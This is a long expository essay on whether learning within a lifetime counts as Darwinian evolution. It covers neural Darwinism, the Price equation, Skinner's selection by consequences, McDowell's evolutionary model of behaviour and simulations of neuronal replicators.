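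This answers the argument from numbers but makes the theory much harder to test, because the theory now fits a rise, a fall or no change in the total. The remaining disagreement is about how new synapses arise. Selectionists think they form largely at random and that activity then sorts them, while constructivists think activity helps determine where they form. In *Neural construction*, Purves (1997) calls this the "instructive influence" of neural activity, which Edelman's immune analogy excludes.

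Garson concludes that both processes occur and that nobody knows which is more common. The kitten experiments support his claim that both occur. After an experimenter closes one eye, fibres serving that eye retract, while fibres serving the open eye grow longer and branch more than they would in a normal kitten. The violinist's practice probably preserves some connections and creates others, so selection is at most part of how she learns.

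### Crick against Michod

A sharp exchange over whether that part is Darwinian followed Edelman's 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was by then working on the brain, reviewed the book two years later. He wrote that "I have not found it possible to make a worthwhile analogy" between natural selection and what happens in the developing brain. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reports that he also told an audience at the University of California, San Diego, that the book contained some good ideas but that readers should not infer that all of it was good.

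Crick was willing to describe synapses as being selected, with a stronger synapse corresponding to a larger number of immune cells. But he thought this description fit almost every theory of neural networks, so we could learn little about Edelman's from it. He was even less happy to describe groups as being selected, because in Edelman's computer simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch, distinct groups emerged only as a confused mass of connections rearranged itself. He thought so large a change was better described as "group formation".

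Garson rejects the charge that synaptic selection is an empty idea. He argues that selection requires members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting. Suppose neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. If the first connection strengthens through use and the second weakens through disuse, but neither affects the other, no selection has occurred. The connections from a kitten's two eyes meet this requirement because they do affect each other, but much ordinary strengthening through use would not.

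The evolutionary theorist Richard Michod also read Edelman's book and found the analogy close, so Crick's verdict surprised him. Organisms that differ in how well they suit their environment leave different numbers of offspring, who inherit their genes, and so the frequency of each genotype changes. Neuronal groups that differ in their wiring respond differently to a stimulus, and the resulting changes in synapses alter how likely each group is to respond again. Michod compared a group's probability of responding to an organism's reproductive success.

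### The Price equation

Fernando and his co-authors trace the disagreement to two meanings of "selection", which they separate with an equation that George Price published in 1970:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Applied to neuronal groups, the symbols have these meanings:

- i identifies a particular group.
- zᵢ is that group's trait, expressed as a number. It could measure how well the group's wiring suits a certain stimulus.
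- wᵢ is the group's fitness, the factor by which its weight in the whole set grows or shrinks. Here the weight is the group's probability of becoming active.
- w̄ is the average fitness, and z̄ the average trait.
- Δ means "change in", so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one round, and Δzᵢ is the change in one group's own trait.
- cov is the covariance, the average of the products wᵢzᵢ minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when groups with higher traits tend to have higher fitness.
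- E is the average over all the groups, counting each by its weight at the start of the round.

Suppose three groups of equal weight have traits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which average 1. The products of trait and fitness are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2, which average 0.6. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. If no group changes its own trait, the second term is zero, and the average trait rises by 0.1 to 0.6.

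Nothing has reproduced. The same three groups are present with the same wiring, but their shares of the total weight have gone from a third each to a sixth, a third and a half. If the same factors apply again, the average rises to about 0.67, and after a third round to about 0.72. Further rounds bring it closer to 0.8, but it can never pass 0.8 because that is the highest trait value in the original stock.

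Now suppose that each group's trait also increases by 0.05 during the first round, perhaps because the group grows some useful new synapses. The second term is then the average of 0.5 × 0.05, 1.0 × 0.05 and 1.5 × 0.05, which is 0.05. The average trait rises by 0.15 in total, to 0.65. The ceiling, set by the best group's trait, rises to 0.85 because of the change within that group, not because of selection.

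The first term measures the sorting of groups that differ, which roughly corresponds to what Lewontin called variational change. The second measures change within the groups, which is roughly his transformational change. If all three groups had a fitness of 1, the first term would be zero, but the average would still rise to 0.55 through growth alone. A strict constructivist expects most learning to appear in the second term.

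Crick's complaint about the simulation can also be put in these terms. While groups are forming, their traits change so much that the second term may outweigh the first. Fernando and colleagues concede this for that stage but argue that selection in Price's sense can act among the groups once they have settled.

### Why the equation fits every kind of selection

Showing that a process obeys Price's equation is easy, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. After one round, group i has the trait zᵢ + Δzᵢ, and its weight has changed by the factor wᵢ. The new average trait, multiplied by w̄, is therefore E(wᵢzᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ). Subtracting the old average, also multiplied by w̄, leaves the covariance of wᵢ and zᵢ, which is E(wᵢzᵢ) − w̄z̄, plus E(wᵢΔzᵢ). The derivation holds whether or not anything multiplied, inherited a trait or was alive.

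Price wanted this generality because he had noticed that people used "selection" both for picking items out of a set and for Darwin's process, in which the offspring are new entities and not a subset of the parents. One of his examples was a row of beakers that hold solutions of different strengths, where the amount of liquid in each beaker changes. He wrote in a letter to a friend that the equation also describes choosing a radio station by turning a dial. The equation also applies to a sieve, where each stone that stays has a fitness of 1 and each stone that falls through has a fitness of 0.

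Michod was right that Edelman's theory has the same form as selection among organisms, but at this level of description, tuning a radio has that form too. Crick was right that something important was missing, which Fernando and colleagues identify as multiplication, one of Maynard Smith's conditions for a unit of evolution. Neuronal groups undergo selection but do not multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for Edelman's theory. Edelman had defended the name as a metaphor, arguing that variation and selection go on continually in the brain, and he thought his critics misunderstood selection. The name is harmless as a metaphor, but it has led readers to expect more from the theory than its mechanism provides.

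The equation is also of little use for predicting how a process will continue. In the worked example, the covariance falls from 0.1 in the first round to about 0.083 in the second. Calculating the second figure requires each group's new weight, which cannot be worked out from the new average trait alone. Maynard Smith said in an interview that he did not understand the equation, because he preferred models of the mechanism to statistical summaries. A model of the mechanism would have to specify what happens to a useful change after it occurs. If the best of the three groups improves from 0.8 to 0.85, amplification makes that group more active but does not change the wiring of the other two, whereas a population of organisms can spread the same improvement to many descendants.

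Fernando and colleagues call Changeux's original theory a "one-shot game" because it has only one round. They concede that the modern picture is more interesting, because synapses keep forming and disappearing in the adult brain, so one could ask whether successive rounds amount to generations. Nanay, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Selectionist Model of Neural Development*, doubts that natural selection adequately models even single connections. The neuroscientist Paul Adams proposed in 1998 that a synapse replicates when it strengthens, but a strengthened synapse is still one synapse, whereas copies in biological evolution normally separate and can then diverge. Adams also sketched synapses that give rise to new ones nearby, which Fernando and colleagues consider much closer to true replication. For the violinist's synapses to evolve in the strict sense, those that survived one round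 would have to pass on to the next round's synapses what made them useful.

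## The view that behaviour evolves within a lifetime

Behaviourists, psychologists who explain what animals do by their surroundings and past experience, look for evolution in acts rather than cells. The violinist's neurons don't reproduce, but she has made millions of bow strokes. Each stroke is brief, and later ones resemble it without matching it. Over the years some ways of bowing have become common and others have disappeared. On the behavioural view, this series of acts evolves.

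### Skinner and Campbell

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked at discs. He called such acts operants and defined them by their effects, so a rat that presses the lever with its nose performs the same operant as one that uses a paw. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes an act more frequent, such as food for a hungry rat. As early as 1953, Skinner compared reinforcement with natural selection, because new forms of behaviour, like mutations, persist or vanish according to their consequences.

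Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, extended the comparison to three levels. Natural selection produces species, reinforcement produces an individual's behaviour, and cultures evolve because groups with useful practices survive. Of the three, only operant conditioning, his name for learning by reinforcement, is fast enough to watch from moment to moment, and he called it "selection in progress".

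His best evidence was shaping, in which a trainer reinforces closer and closer approximations to a complex act. Suppose a rat presses a lever with a force of 10 to 20 grams, and an experimenter starts rewarding only presses above 17 with food. Harder presses become more common, and because every press varies a little, the rat now occasionally reaches 24. The experimenter raises the requirement to 22, then keeps raising it until the rat regularly presses with 40 grams, which it never did at the start. Amplification alone could never lift the average trait of the three neuronal groups above 0.8, the best value in the original stock, but shaping is limited only by the rat's strength, because each round of variation starts from what the previous round selected. Operant learning is therefore cumulative, which is what distinguishes evolution in the strict sense from a single round of sorting.

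Skinner also answered the developmental view, arguing that theories of fixed stages, such as Freud's, mistake age for a cause. He thought that as behaviour becomes more complex, it can have new consequences, and these produce the next stage. The violinist could not enjoy the sound of her own vibrato until she could hold a steady note. This explains the order of her progress without an internal timetable, but not why younger children recover speech better after losing a hemisphere. That pattern suggests that age affects how well people learn from consequences.

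A habit can also succeed, in the sense of being repeated more often, while harming the person who has it. Skinner held that animals inherit a susceptibility to certain reinforcers because it helped their ancestors survive, but pointed out that the behaviour it produces may not be adaptive. For example, people eat unhealthy food because it tastes good.

Skinner conceded two points that critics later raised. He accepted that species pass on traits and cultures pass on practices, but that reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it remains part of what the individual does. He also wrote that the physical basis of operant conditioning had not yet been discovered.

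In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell offered a broader formula, "blind variation and selective retention". It requires a source of variation, a consistent standard of selection and a way of keeping the variants that pass. By "blind" he meant that the learner produces variants without knowing which will work, a condition that other theorists dispute. Campbell applied the formula to thought as well as action. If the violinist tries out fingerings in her head, she is still varying and selecting, but she judges them by imagined sound instead of real sound. Campbell later worded the third requirement as preserving or propagating the successful variants. Learning that stores a good fingering without copying it can therefore fit his formula without meeting Maynard Smith's conditions.

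### Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition

In *A general account of selection* (2001), the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn sought a stricter definition of selection that would cover natural selection, the immune response and operant learning without also covering almost everything else. Price's equation is too broad to meet this standard, since it also applies to tuning a radio.

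Hull, Langman and Glenn define selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they fared in their surroundings. Replication and interaction have to alternate, so that a change arising in one round of copying can spread or die out in the next. Sorting stones with a sieve is not selection under this definition, because the sieve doesn't copy the stones.

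The things copied in this cycle are what Dawkins called replicators. Hull later added the term "interactor" for whatever interacts with its environment as a unit and so affects which replicators are copied. A lineage is whatever continues, changed or unchanged, through a series of copies. In natural selection, genes are the main replicators and organisms the main interactors. In the immune response, antibodies interact with an invader inside the body, and the organism only contains the process.

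In operant learning, the interactor is the response. When a violinist bows a string, for example, the sound affects whether the violinist bows that way again. Hull and colleagues stress that most of these interactions include parts of the world outside the organism, so they do not treat the organism as a container here. The lineage is a series of related responses, such as all the violinist's attempts at one shift of the left hand. Reinforcement makes some forms of the shift recur more often than others, and this differential recurrence takes the place of differential reproduction.

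Hull and colleagues also argue that all three processes are extremely wasteful, and that this waste is the main reason they can produce complex new things. If they are right, the violinist's thousands of bad shifts helped her arrive at a good one.

Suppose an experimenter plots the intervals between a pigeon's pecks before and after changing the schedule, which is the rule for which pecks earn food. The intervals vary in both periods, but the new schedule makes some lengths more common and others rarer. A biologist could draw a similar pair of curves for beak size in a finch population before and after a drought.

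The pigeon's curves show variation and a response to consequences. They do not show heredity because, as with Johannsen's mixed crop, a curve for a whole population cannot show what descends from what. The intervals may have changed because pecks with well-timed pauses gave rise to more pecks like themselves. Or the bird may have reset a single internal timer that governs all its pecks, without any competition among them.

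### Responses that occur one at a time

Many bean plants grow in a field at once and compete for the same soil, but a pigeon finishes one peck before it begins the next. If only one response exists at any moment, it is hard to see what it competes with. *Selection without multiple replicators?*, John Pepper and Thorbjørn Knudsen's commentary on the 2001 article, raises this difficulty in its title.

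In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, the behaviour analyst William Baum compares rival ways of doing a job to alleles, the alternative versions of a gene. An animal might catch termites with its fingers, a leaf, a stick or the stem of a leaf, and each method has a frequency that can rise or fall. An observer measures these frequencies by counting responses over a period long enough to give a fair sample but short enough that little changes during it. Baum points out that a count of genes in a living population is also a simplification, since births and deaths continue during the count.

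Behaviours can compete even when they occur at different times. Suppose the violinist plays a certain passage 20 times a day, 12 times with one fingering and eight with another. A month later, she uses the first fingering 18 times a day and the second twice. She can play the passage only so often, so each repetition with the first fingering is one that she could have played with the second. This satisfies Garson's requirement that the members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting. But two fingerings that never exist at the same time cannot exchange parts, as two organisms do when they mate.

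### McDowell's population of possible acts

The psychologist Jack McDowell avoids the difficulty by supposing that a population of possible acts lies behind the acts an animal performs. According to Emory University, where McDowell's laboratory studies operant behaviour, his model has rules for selection, reproduction and mutation. Each possible act has a "genotype", a string of ten binary digits, and a "phenotype", the whole number that the string represents. In outline, the program works like this:

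1. It picks one act at random from a population of, say, 100, and performs it.
2. If the act's number falls within a range that stands for pressing a lever, the schedule may deliver a reinforcer.
3. After a reinforcer, the program chooses parents for the next generation, favouring acts whose numbers are close to that of the reinforced act. If there was no reinforcer, it chooses parents at random.
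4. Each new act takes every digit from one or other of its two parents, and the new acts replace the old population.
5. The program flips a digit in a few of the new acts, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose the parents are 471, written 0111010111, and 480, written 0111100000. They share their first four digits, so all their offspring begin with 0111 and lie between 448 and 503. The offspring therefore resemble their parents but are not identical to them. A mutation can cause a much larger change. Flipping the first digit of 471 gives 983, which may represent an entirely different act.

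McDowell's possible acts multiply, vary and inherit, so they meet Maynard Smith's conditions inside the computer. The model is useful because it makes numerical predictions that psychologists can compare with the behaviour of live animals. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior Analysis*, to give *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* its full title, describes the first test, published in 2004. The program received reinforcers at irregular intervals, and its rate of responding closely followed a curve that psychologists already used for animals:

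B = kr / (r + rₑ)

Here B is the rate of responding, r is the rate of reinforcement, k is the upper limit that B approaches, and rₑ is the rate of reinforcement at which B is half of k. If k is 100 responses a minute and rₑ is 20 reinforcers an hour, then 20 reinforcers an hour produce 50 responses a minute, 60 produce 75, and 180 produce 90, so extra reinforcers have less and less effect. Under certain conditions, the program's responses were also consistent with patterns from earlier experiments on rats.

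Later tests gave the program two alternatives. McDowell (2021), in *Empirical Matching, Matching Theory, and an Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, reviews highlights from 60 years of research on such choices. The usual equation relates the ratio of responses to the ratios of reward:

B₁/B₂ = b (r₁/r₂)ᵖ (m₁/m₂)ᵍ

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two alternatives, r is again the rate of reinforcement, m is the size of each reinforcer, and b measures any bias towards one side. The exponents p and g measure how sensitive the animal is to rate and size. If both were 1 and there was no bias, an animal would respond twice as often to a lever that delivered reinforcers twice as often. Real animals usually respond to it slightly less than twice as often.

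Responses in McDowell's program also rise less than proportionally with reward. An abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reports average exponents of 0.83 for reward rate and 0.68 for reward size over a range of moderate mutation rates, and describes both as comparable to those of live organisms. With these exponents and no bias, a lever rewarded twice as often receives about 1.8 times as many responses, and a lever whose rewards are twice as large receives about 1.6 times as many. The equations emerged from the program's rules of selection, reproduction and mutation, and nobody wrote them into it.

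This impressive result shows that evolution among possible acts would be enough to produce some well-known regularities in behaviour. It doesn't show that animals produce them this way, since a different mechanism might do so too. *Approximating McDowell’s Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, a thesis from Emory, compared McDowell's model with neural networks on twelve quantitative findings about behaviour. At first the networks' results differed from the model's. The thesis traced important features of the model's behaviour to genetic drift, which is change in a population due to chance. Drift occurs in the model because the program picks parents at random whenever no reinforcer arrives.

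Reinforcing one of the networks slightly at every step, whatever it did, had roughly the same effect as drift, and its behaviour then converged with that of McDowell's model. Adjusting the connections of a single network can therefore produce much the same behaviour as breeding a population of acts. Both accounts might fit a record of a rat's lever presses equally well. To choose between them, researchers would have to look in the rat's brain for a set of possible acts that it copies, but nothing in the model represents a neuron.

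### Recurrence without copying

If the possible acts exist only in the model, then what evolves must be the acts an animal performs, and it is unclear what copies them. When a B cell divides, its daughter cells inherit the gene for its antibody, but a violinist's bow stroke is over before she makes the next one, and leaves only its effects on her brain and surroundings. Hull and colleagues attribute changes in the nervous system to the interactions between responses and the world, but those changes are not in themselves copies of anything.

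Baum replies that an evolutionary process needs variation, recurrence and selection, but not copying, which is only the form that recurrence takes in genes. Darwin could explain evolution without knowing about DNA because he needed only the fact that parents' traits tend to reappear in their offspring. Acts recur by other means, such as stimulus control, the tendency of an act to occur when a particular stimulus is present. When the violinist sees a familiar passage, for example, she plays it with the familiar fingering. Baum describes this as transmission from an individual to the same individual at a later time.

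Recurrence alone is too weak a condition for evolution. Suppose a householder enjoys yellow flames and keeps buying the wood that produces them. Fires in that hearth vary and recur, and yellow ones become more common because of their effect on the householder. Yet no fire has passed on its colour, which is why Maynard Smith used fire as an example of something that cannot evolve. Baum could reply that the householder's habit of buying wood is what evolves. That seems right, but the explanation then depends on something in the householder that persists between fires and can change.

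Operant learning resembles evolution more than fire does in one important way, because accidental changes can carry forward. If a violinist's finger lands slightly differently one day and the note sounds better, her later attempts may cluster around the new position, and further accidents can then improve on it. Shaping would be impossible otherwise. The new finger position influences later ones through her brain, which produces all of them. Johannsen similarly explained the resemblance between a mother bean and its offspring by a disposition at work in both. But a bean's size does not change that disposition, whereas a successful finger placement changes the violinist's disposition to play the note that way.

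### The missing stimuli

Hull and colleagues discuss responses and their consequences but largely leave out the stimuli that precede a response. A commentary on their article objected that this omission fits poorly with a definition that emphasises the environment so heavily. Their account also leaves out classical conditioning, in which Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that food was coming. The dogs did not have to do anything to get the food, so no consequence selected their salivation.

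In Baum's account, stimuli help bring acts back. Carsta Simon, a behaviour analyst, and the biologist Dag Hessen go further and treat classical conditioning as selection too. Their paper, *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, relies on an experiment in which Robert Rescorla exposed rats to two-minute tones and brief electric shocks. One group received shocks only during the tones. In the other group, shocks were just as likely when there was no tone. Both groups experienced tones and shocks together, but only the first learned to associate them. Simon and Hessen conclude that the relation between tone and shock selected the tone from everything else in the chamber, such as its smell, light and texture.

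The tone was selected over the smell, but neither reproduced. Simon and Hessen's central image has the same problem. They describe natural selection and learning within a lifetime as two sieves, and call the second an evolutionary process in its own right, but a sieve is the standard example of sorting without inheritance. Their examples do show that experience selects among stimuli as well as acts. Rescorla's rats are weaker evidence than shaping that learning is evolution, because the stimuli they learned about form no lineage that a later round of selection could improve.

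Three years after the original article, Hull and Glenn, two of its three authors, returned to operant learning in *Multiply concurrent replication* (2004), a reply to further criticism. They kept the definition and called gene-based evolution and the immune response "relatively unproblematic" examples of it, but wrote that operant learning and cultural evolution "pose more serious problems". The concession carries weight because Glenn is herself a behaviour analyst. Their definition should also lead us to expect this difficulty, because it requires replication, and immunologists can point to the dividing cell and the gene it copies. To meet the same standard, behaviourists need to find something comparable for a violinist's bow stroke, and the only place left to look is the violinist's brain.

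## The view that activity patterns reproduce in the brain

The violinist's neurons don't multiply while she plays, but their patterns of activity might. According to Darwinian neurodynamics, groups of neurons copy these patterns from one another, much as a whistled tune spreads through a crowd when each person picks it up from a neighbour, sometimes gets a note wrong, and passes on the altered version. If the groups copy good patterns more often than bad ones, the patterns evolve in the strict sense, even though the neurons themselves never divide.

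The evolving population then consists of patterns. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* points out that the same neurons and synapses can produce different patterns at different moments, so one piece of tissue can host many replicators over time.

### Calvin's hexagons and Adams's synapses

The neurophysiologist William Calvin proposed in the 1980s and 1990s that firing patterns copy themselves across the surface of the cortex. He thought that certain cells in its upper layers each excite a ring of tissue about half a millimetre away. A neuron where two of these rings cross receives input from both cells, and if they fire in step, it tends to fire with them. Neighbouring cells recruit their own counterparts in the same way, so a whole patch of activity could spread over the cortex as a mosaic of hexagonal copies.

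Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, argue that Calvin's mechanism copies a firing pattern but not the connections that sustain it. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B through a strong synapse in the original patch. Calvin's rings can make a second pair of neurons fire along with A and B, but they do not build a strong synapse between the second pair. Once the original falls silent, the copy has no wiring to keep the pattern going. It is as if the building blocks of a new DNA strand lined up along the old strand but never joined to each other. In a 2012 review, Fernando and colleagues add that there is no evidence for the ring of excitation, and that nobody had turned Calvin's sketch into a working model.

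Paul Adams counted the strengthening of a synapse as replication and its weakening as death. In his scheme, a neuron's array of inputs corresponds to a genotype, and a mutation occurs when a synapse due to strengthen makes contact with a neighbouring cell instead. Adams saw that too many of these stray contacts would ruin what a circuit had learned, so he proposed a form of proofreading in which certain cells deep in the cortex would detect whether the neurons on both sides of a connection fire together, and would let it strengthen only if they did. But a single synapse holds very little information. A musician's fingering for a difficult passage depends on connections among many cells, so a replicator that carried it would have to be much larger than a synapse.

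### Copying a circuit

The neuronal replicator hypothesis, which Chrisantha Fernando and Eörs Szathmáry developed with several co-authors, holds that larger units of this kind exist in the brain. Their 2008 model copies the wiring of a small circuit from one layer of simulated neurons to another, using only the first layer's firing. Each neuron in the first layer has a strong connection to a counterpart in the second, and random pulses make the first layer's neurons fire occasionally. If neuron A drives neuron B in the first layer, A's counterpart usually fires just before B's, and that timing strengthens the synapse from A's counterpart to B's.

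The reconstruction often goes wrong. If neuron A drives neuron B and B drives neuron C, then A fires before C, and the second layer may add a direct connection from A to C that the original lacks. With neurons firing about five times a second, the basic mechanism correctly copied 2 of 15 three-neuron circuits. Slowing the firing to once a second raised this to 8. The team then added neurons that compare the two layers and correct mistakes, along with a rule that stops activity from spreading sideways through a layer.

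With these additions, the copies were accurate enough for evolution. In each generation, the program copied a circuit, added one random synapse to the copy, tested both versions and erased the worse one. A six-neuron circuit came very close to an arbitrary target wiring within 300 generations. But each copy had taken 1,000 seconds of simulated time in the earlier tests, so 300 generations would take about three and a half days at that rate. Fernando and colleagues concede that there is little evidence for one of the two kinds of correcting neuron.

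Copying activity is quicker than copying wiring. In 2010 Fernando, Szathmáry and Richard Goldstein described a simpler scheme, in which neurons stay either on or off and gates let one layer copy its pattern to another. Two later models combine activity copying with ordinary learning.

### Networks that recall and relearn

*Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, by András Szilágyi and his co-authors, builds its model from attractor networks, a standard way to model long-term memory. Each neuron in such a network is either firing or silent, and connects to all the others. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connections between neurons that are in the same state and weakens the rest. If it later receives a damaged version of the pattern, each neuron switches on or off according to its total input, and the network usually settles back into the original. The stored pattern is called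 an attractor because similar starting points lead to it. The paper uses a learning rule that lets a network of 200 neurons hold about 50 patterns, with new ones gradually replacing old ones.

Their basic population had 20 networks of 200 neurons each. A candidate solution was a pattern of 200 firing or silent neurons, and its fitness was the proportion that matched a target pattern. After a random start, each generation went as follows:

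1. Every network receives the best pattern of the previous round, with a 0.5 per cent chance of error for each neuron. On average, one neuron in the 200 is wrong.
2. Each network settles into a pattern, which becomes its output.
3. The program scores all the outputs and picks the best.
4. Some of the networks learn the winning pattern, now with a 1 per cent chance of error for each neuron, and lose older memories as a result.
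5. The winning pattern goes back to all the networks as the next input.

Without the fourth step, the model selects but does not evolve. Starting from random memories, it found the best pattern that any network had stored but did not improve on it. The team then planted a series of 20 patterns leading to the target, one in each network. The model reached the target in a few jumps, typically through networks 3, 11, 17 and 20, but only because the team had already stored the target in network 20.

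With the fourth step in place, the networks reached the target from random memories, with no planted route. Improvements accumulate because a network that learns a slightly altered pattern can recall it later, and the next round can alter it again. The search went faster when more networks relearned in each generation, though with diminishing returns. The number of generations stayed near its minimum when the error rate of the inputs was between about 0.3 and 0.7 per cent, and rose rapidly outside that range. Selection needs errors to supply variation, but too many make the offspring unlike their parents.

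Memory was of little use on this simple problem, but it helped when the target alternated between two patterns every 2,000 generations. After 12,000 generations, the team switched off learning and gave the networks random inputs each time the target changed. The population still produced the right pattern at once, because at least a few networks recalled it and selection spread their output to the rest.

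In the hardest test, 100 neighbouring populations, each of ten networks, with 100,000 neurons in all, searched for the single best pattern of 100 neurons. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Many are local optima, meaning that any small change makes them worse even though better patterns exist. The networks found the best pattern in about 10,000 generations.

The method succeeded, but on a problem that suited it. The problem had ten separate blocks, so populations could solve different blocks and then exchange the results. The program also mutated and recombined the patterns in this test, instead of leaving all the variation to the networks. The result is therefore better evidence that networks of neurons could store and pass on an evolving population than that they could carry out every step unaided.

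Speed is another difficulty. Szilágyi's team estimates that a changed synapse takes seconds to minutes to have a reliable effect. At two seconds a generation, 10,000 generations would take about five and a half hours, and at one minute they would take about a week. Either is too slow to produce a sudden idea, though perhaps not to learn a passage that the violinist works on for days.

### One network trains another

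In the 2021 model by Dániel Czégel and colleagues, the replicator is a signal that varies over time. Each network has 1,000 neurons with fixed connections between them. A single output neuron combines their activity through weights, and learning changes only those weights. Very different networks can therefore learn to produce nearly the same signal.

The networks are arranged in a row or on a grid, and each compares its signal with those of its neighbours. If a neighbour's signal is better, that neighbour becomes the teacher. The learner adjusts its output weights until it roughly reproduces the teacher's signal in place of its own. The copy differs slightly because the training is imperfect. If a third network can learn the altered signal, the difference is heritable.

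*Novelty and imitation within the brain* applies this to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program reads a signal's height at regular intervals, once for each city, and the order of the heights gives the order of the visits. The test used ten Hungarian cities, which allow about 180,000 different round trips. A population of 100 networks found the shortest after 11 generations, having tried at most about 1,200 signals. This was a single run, and a computer could easily check every route. Czégel's team offers the example as an illustration and does not claim to compete with specialised methods.

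The team also used a family of artificial problems known as NK landscapes. In the main tests, each candidate was a string of 20 binary digits, so there were about a million. A candidate's fitness was the sum of several components. Each component depended on five of the digits and had a random value for each of their 32 combinations. Changing one digit can therefore improve one component and spoil another, which creates many local optima. To compare different landscapes, the team converted fitness into information gain:

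I = −log₂ q

Here q is the fraction of all possible strings that are at least as fit as the one being scored. A median string has q = 1/2 and scores 1 bit, a string at the edge of the top quarter scores 2 bits, and the best of the million scores 20 bits. In every run the team reports from these tests, the score rose in jumps as rare mutations improved on the best signal, and the population kept its gains between jumps. The runs varied so much that the team judged an average uninformative.

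### The error threshold

A population can keep its gains only if copying is accurate enough. In genetics, the error threshold is the mutation rate above which selection can no longer preserve the best type. Suppose a pattern involves 200 neurons and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being copied wrongly. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the best pattern makes two copies for each one its rivals make, it leaves 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 perfect copies for each of theirs, so it becomes rarer until it is lost. If it makes three, it leaves 1.1 and persists. Patterns with more neurons need either more accurate copying or a larger advantage.

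Attractor networks ease this problem by settling back into stored patterns, which removes small errors but also small improvements. Szilágyi's team acknowledges that recall works against variation, although it can also pull a poor pattern quickly towards a better one.

Czégel's team looked for a threshold by adding random noise to each signal after copying and measuring how much information the population had retained by the 200th generation. The retained information collapsed abruptly once the noise reached a certain level. That level depends on how the team scaled its artificial signals, so it can't be applied to real neurons. Weaker selection, in which worse signals sometimes became teachers, caused only a gradual decline. If brains do copy patterns, copying accuracy is therefore the first thing to measure.

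### Genotype and phenotype in the models

In Czégel's model, the signal serves as the genotype and the route it represents as the phenotype. Networks copy signals, but selection depends only on how short the route is. Many signals can represent the same route, just as beans from different pure lines can be the same size. Equally good signals may also differ in how likely a small error is to improve them.

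In Szilágyi's model, the patterns stored in memory correspond to genotypes and the recalled pattern to the phenotype. The two are less separate than in animals, because networks can learn a recalled pattern along with any errors it has picked up. Changes in the phenotype can then enter the genotype, which the paper calls Lamarckian inheritance.

De Vladar and Szathmáry (2015), in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, instead match a neuron to a position on the genome, its on or off state to a version of the gene there, and a whole circuit to an individual organism. In their equations, learning combined with selection reaches a solution faster than mutation combined with selection. But they assume an infinite number of circuits and treat the copying as a "black box", so their result applies to brains only if brains have some means of copying that the model leaves out.

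All these genotypes belong to patterns, not people. If such a process took place in the violinist's brain, both the signals and the solutions would be part of her phenotype.

### When copying helps

Copying matters most when there are too many possibilities to try. If a passage has 30 notes and the violinist can play each with any of four fingers, there are 4³⁰ possible fingerings, more than a billion billion. She could use hill-climbing, which means starting with one fingering, changing one note at a time and keeping each change that helps. Hill-climbing needs no copying, but it stops at the first local optimum. Reaching a better fingering may require changing five notes at once, because changing any one of them alone makes the passage harder.

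In a 2012 review, Fernando and colleagues compare search methods to robots looking for the highest point in a mountain range. Robots that climb independently waste effort, because each may get stuck on a minor peak. Giving more search time to the robots that are already high up helps, and competition does roughly this in Edelman's theory. With copying, the high robots can also call the others to join them, so the whole group explores from the best place found so far.

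The review tests this on a simulated robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light. Each candidate consisted of a small artificial neural network that controlled the robot and a choice of which camera pixels the network used. Every method had eight million trials in total.

| Search method | Copies good candidates? | Mean final score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
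| Evolving population spread over a grid | Yes | 1.00 |
| A second evolutionary algorithm | Yes | 0.82 |
| Population of hill-climbers, with more trials for the better ones | No | 0.38 |
| Hill-climbers that restart from random points (five versions) | No | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The most informative comparison is between the evolving population on the grid and the population of hill-climbers that competed for trials. The two programs differed only in that the evolving population copied candidates. It reached a perfect score in all 85 runs, while the best run without copying reached 0.51. Neither program recombined candidates, so the difference in scores came from copying. However, according to the review, nobody has fully explained why copying helps so much.

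One likely reason copying helps is that it leaves the original intact, so a bad change doesn't destroy what already worked. A circuit that could undo its last change would have the same protection without copying. Some networks also improve through random changes and reward without keeping any record of their earlier states.

Copying does not always help. In 1994 Melanie Mitchell, John Holland and Stephanie Forrest found that a hill-climber beat a genetic algorithm on the "Royal Road" problem, where theory suggested that the genetic algorithm should do well. When a landscape has many smooth peaks that are easy to reach, hill-climbing from random starting points can do as well as evolution or better. Szilágyi's team likewise found that attractor networks might be slower than hill-climbers when the target stays the same. Neural tissue uses a lot of energy, so Czégel's team expects brains to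 maintain a population of candidates only if it offers a large advantage over simpler methods. It is unclear how many everyday problems are rugged enough to provide that advantage.

### What recordings would have to show

All the evidence for evolving patterns so far comes from simulations. Fernando and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they did not know whether such patterns exist in the brain. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, are sympathetic to the idea but call the mechanisms hypothetical. Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) present the newest model in *From Bayes to Darwin*, proposing how copying could have arisen in brains that first used many parallel guesses to draw inferences. They too describe fast Darwinian dynamics in brains as "hypothesized".

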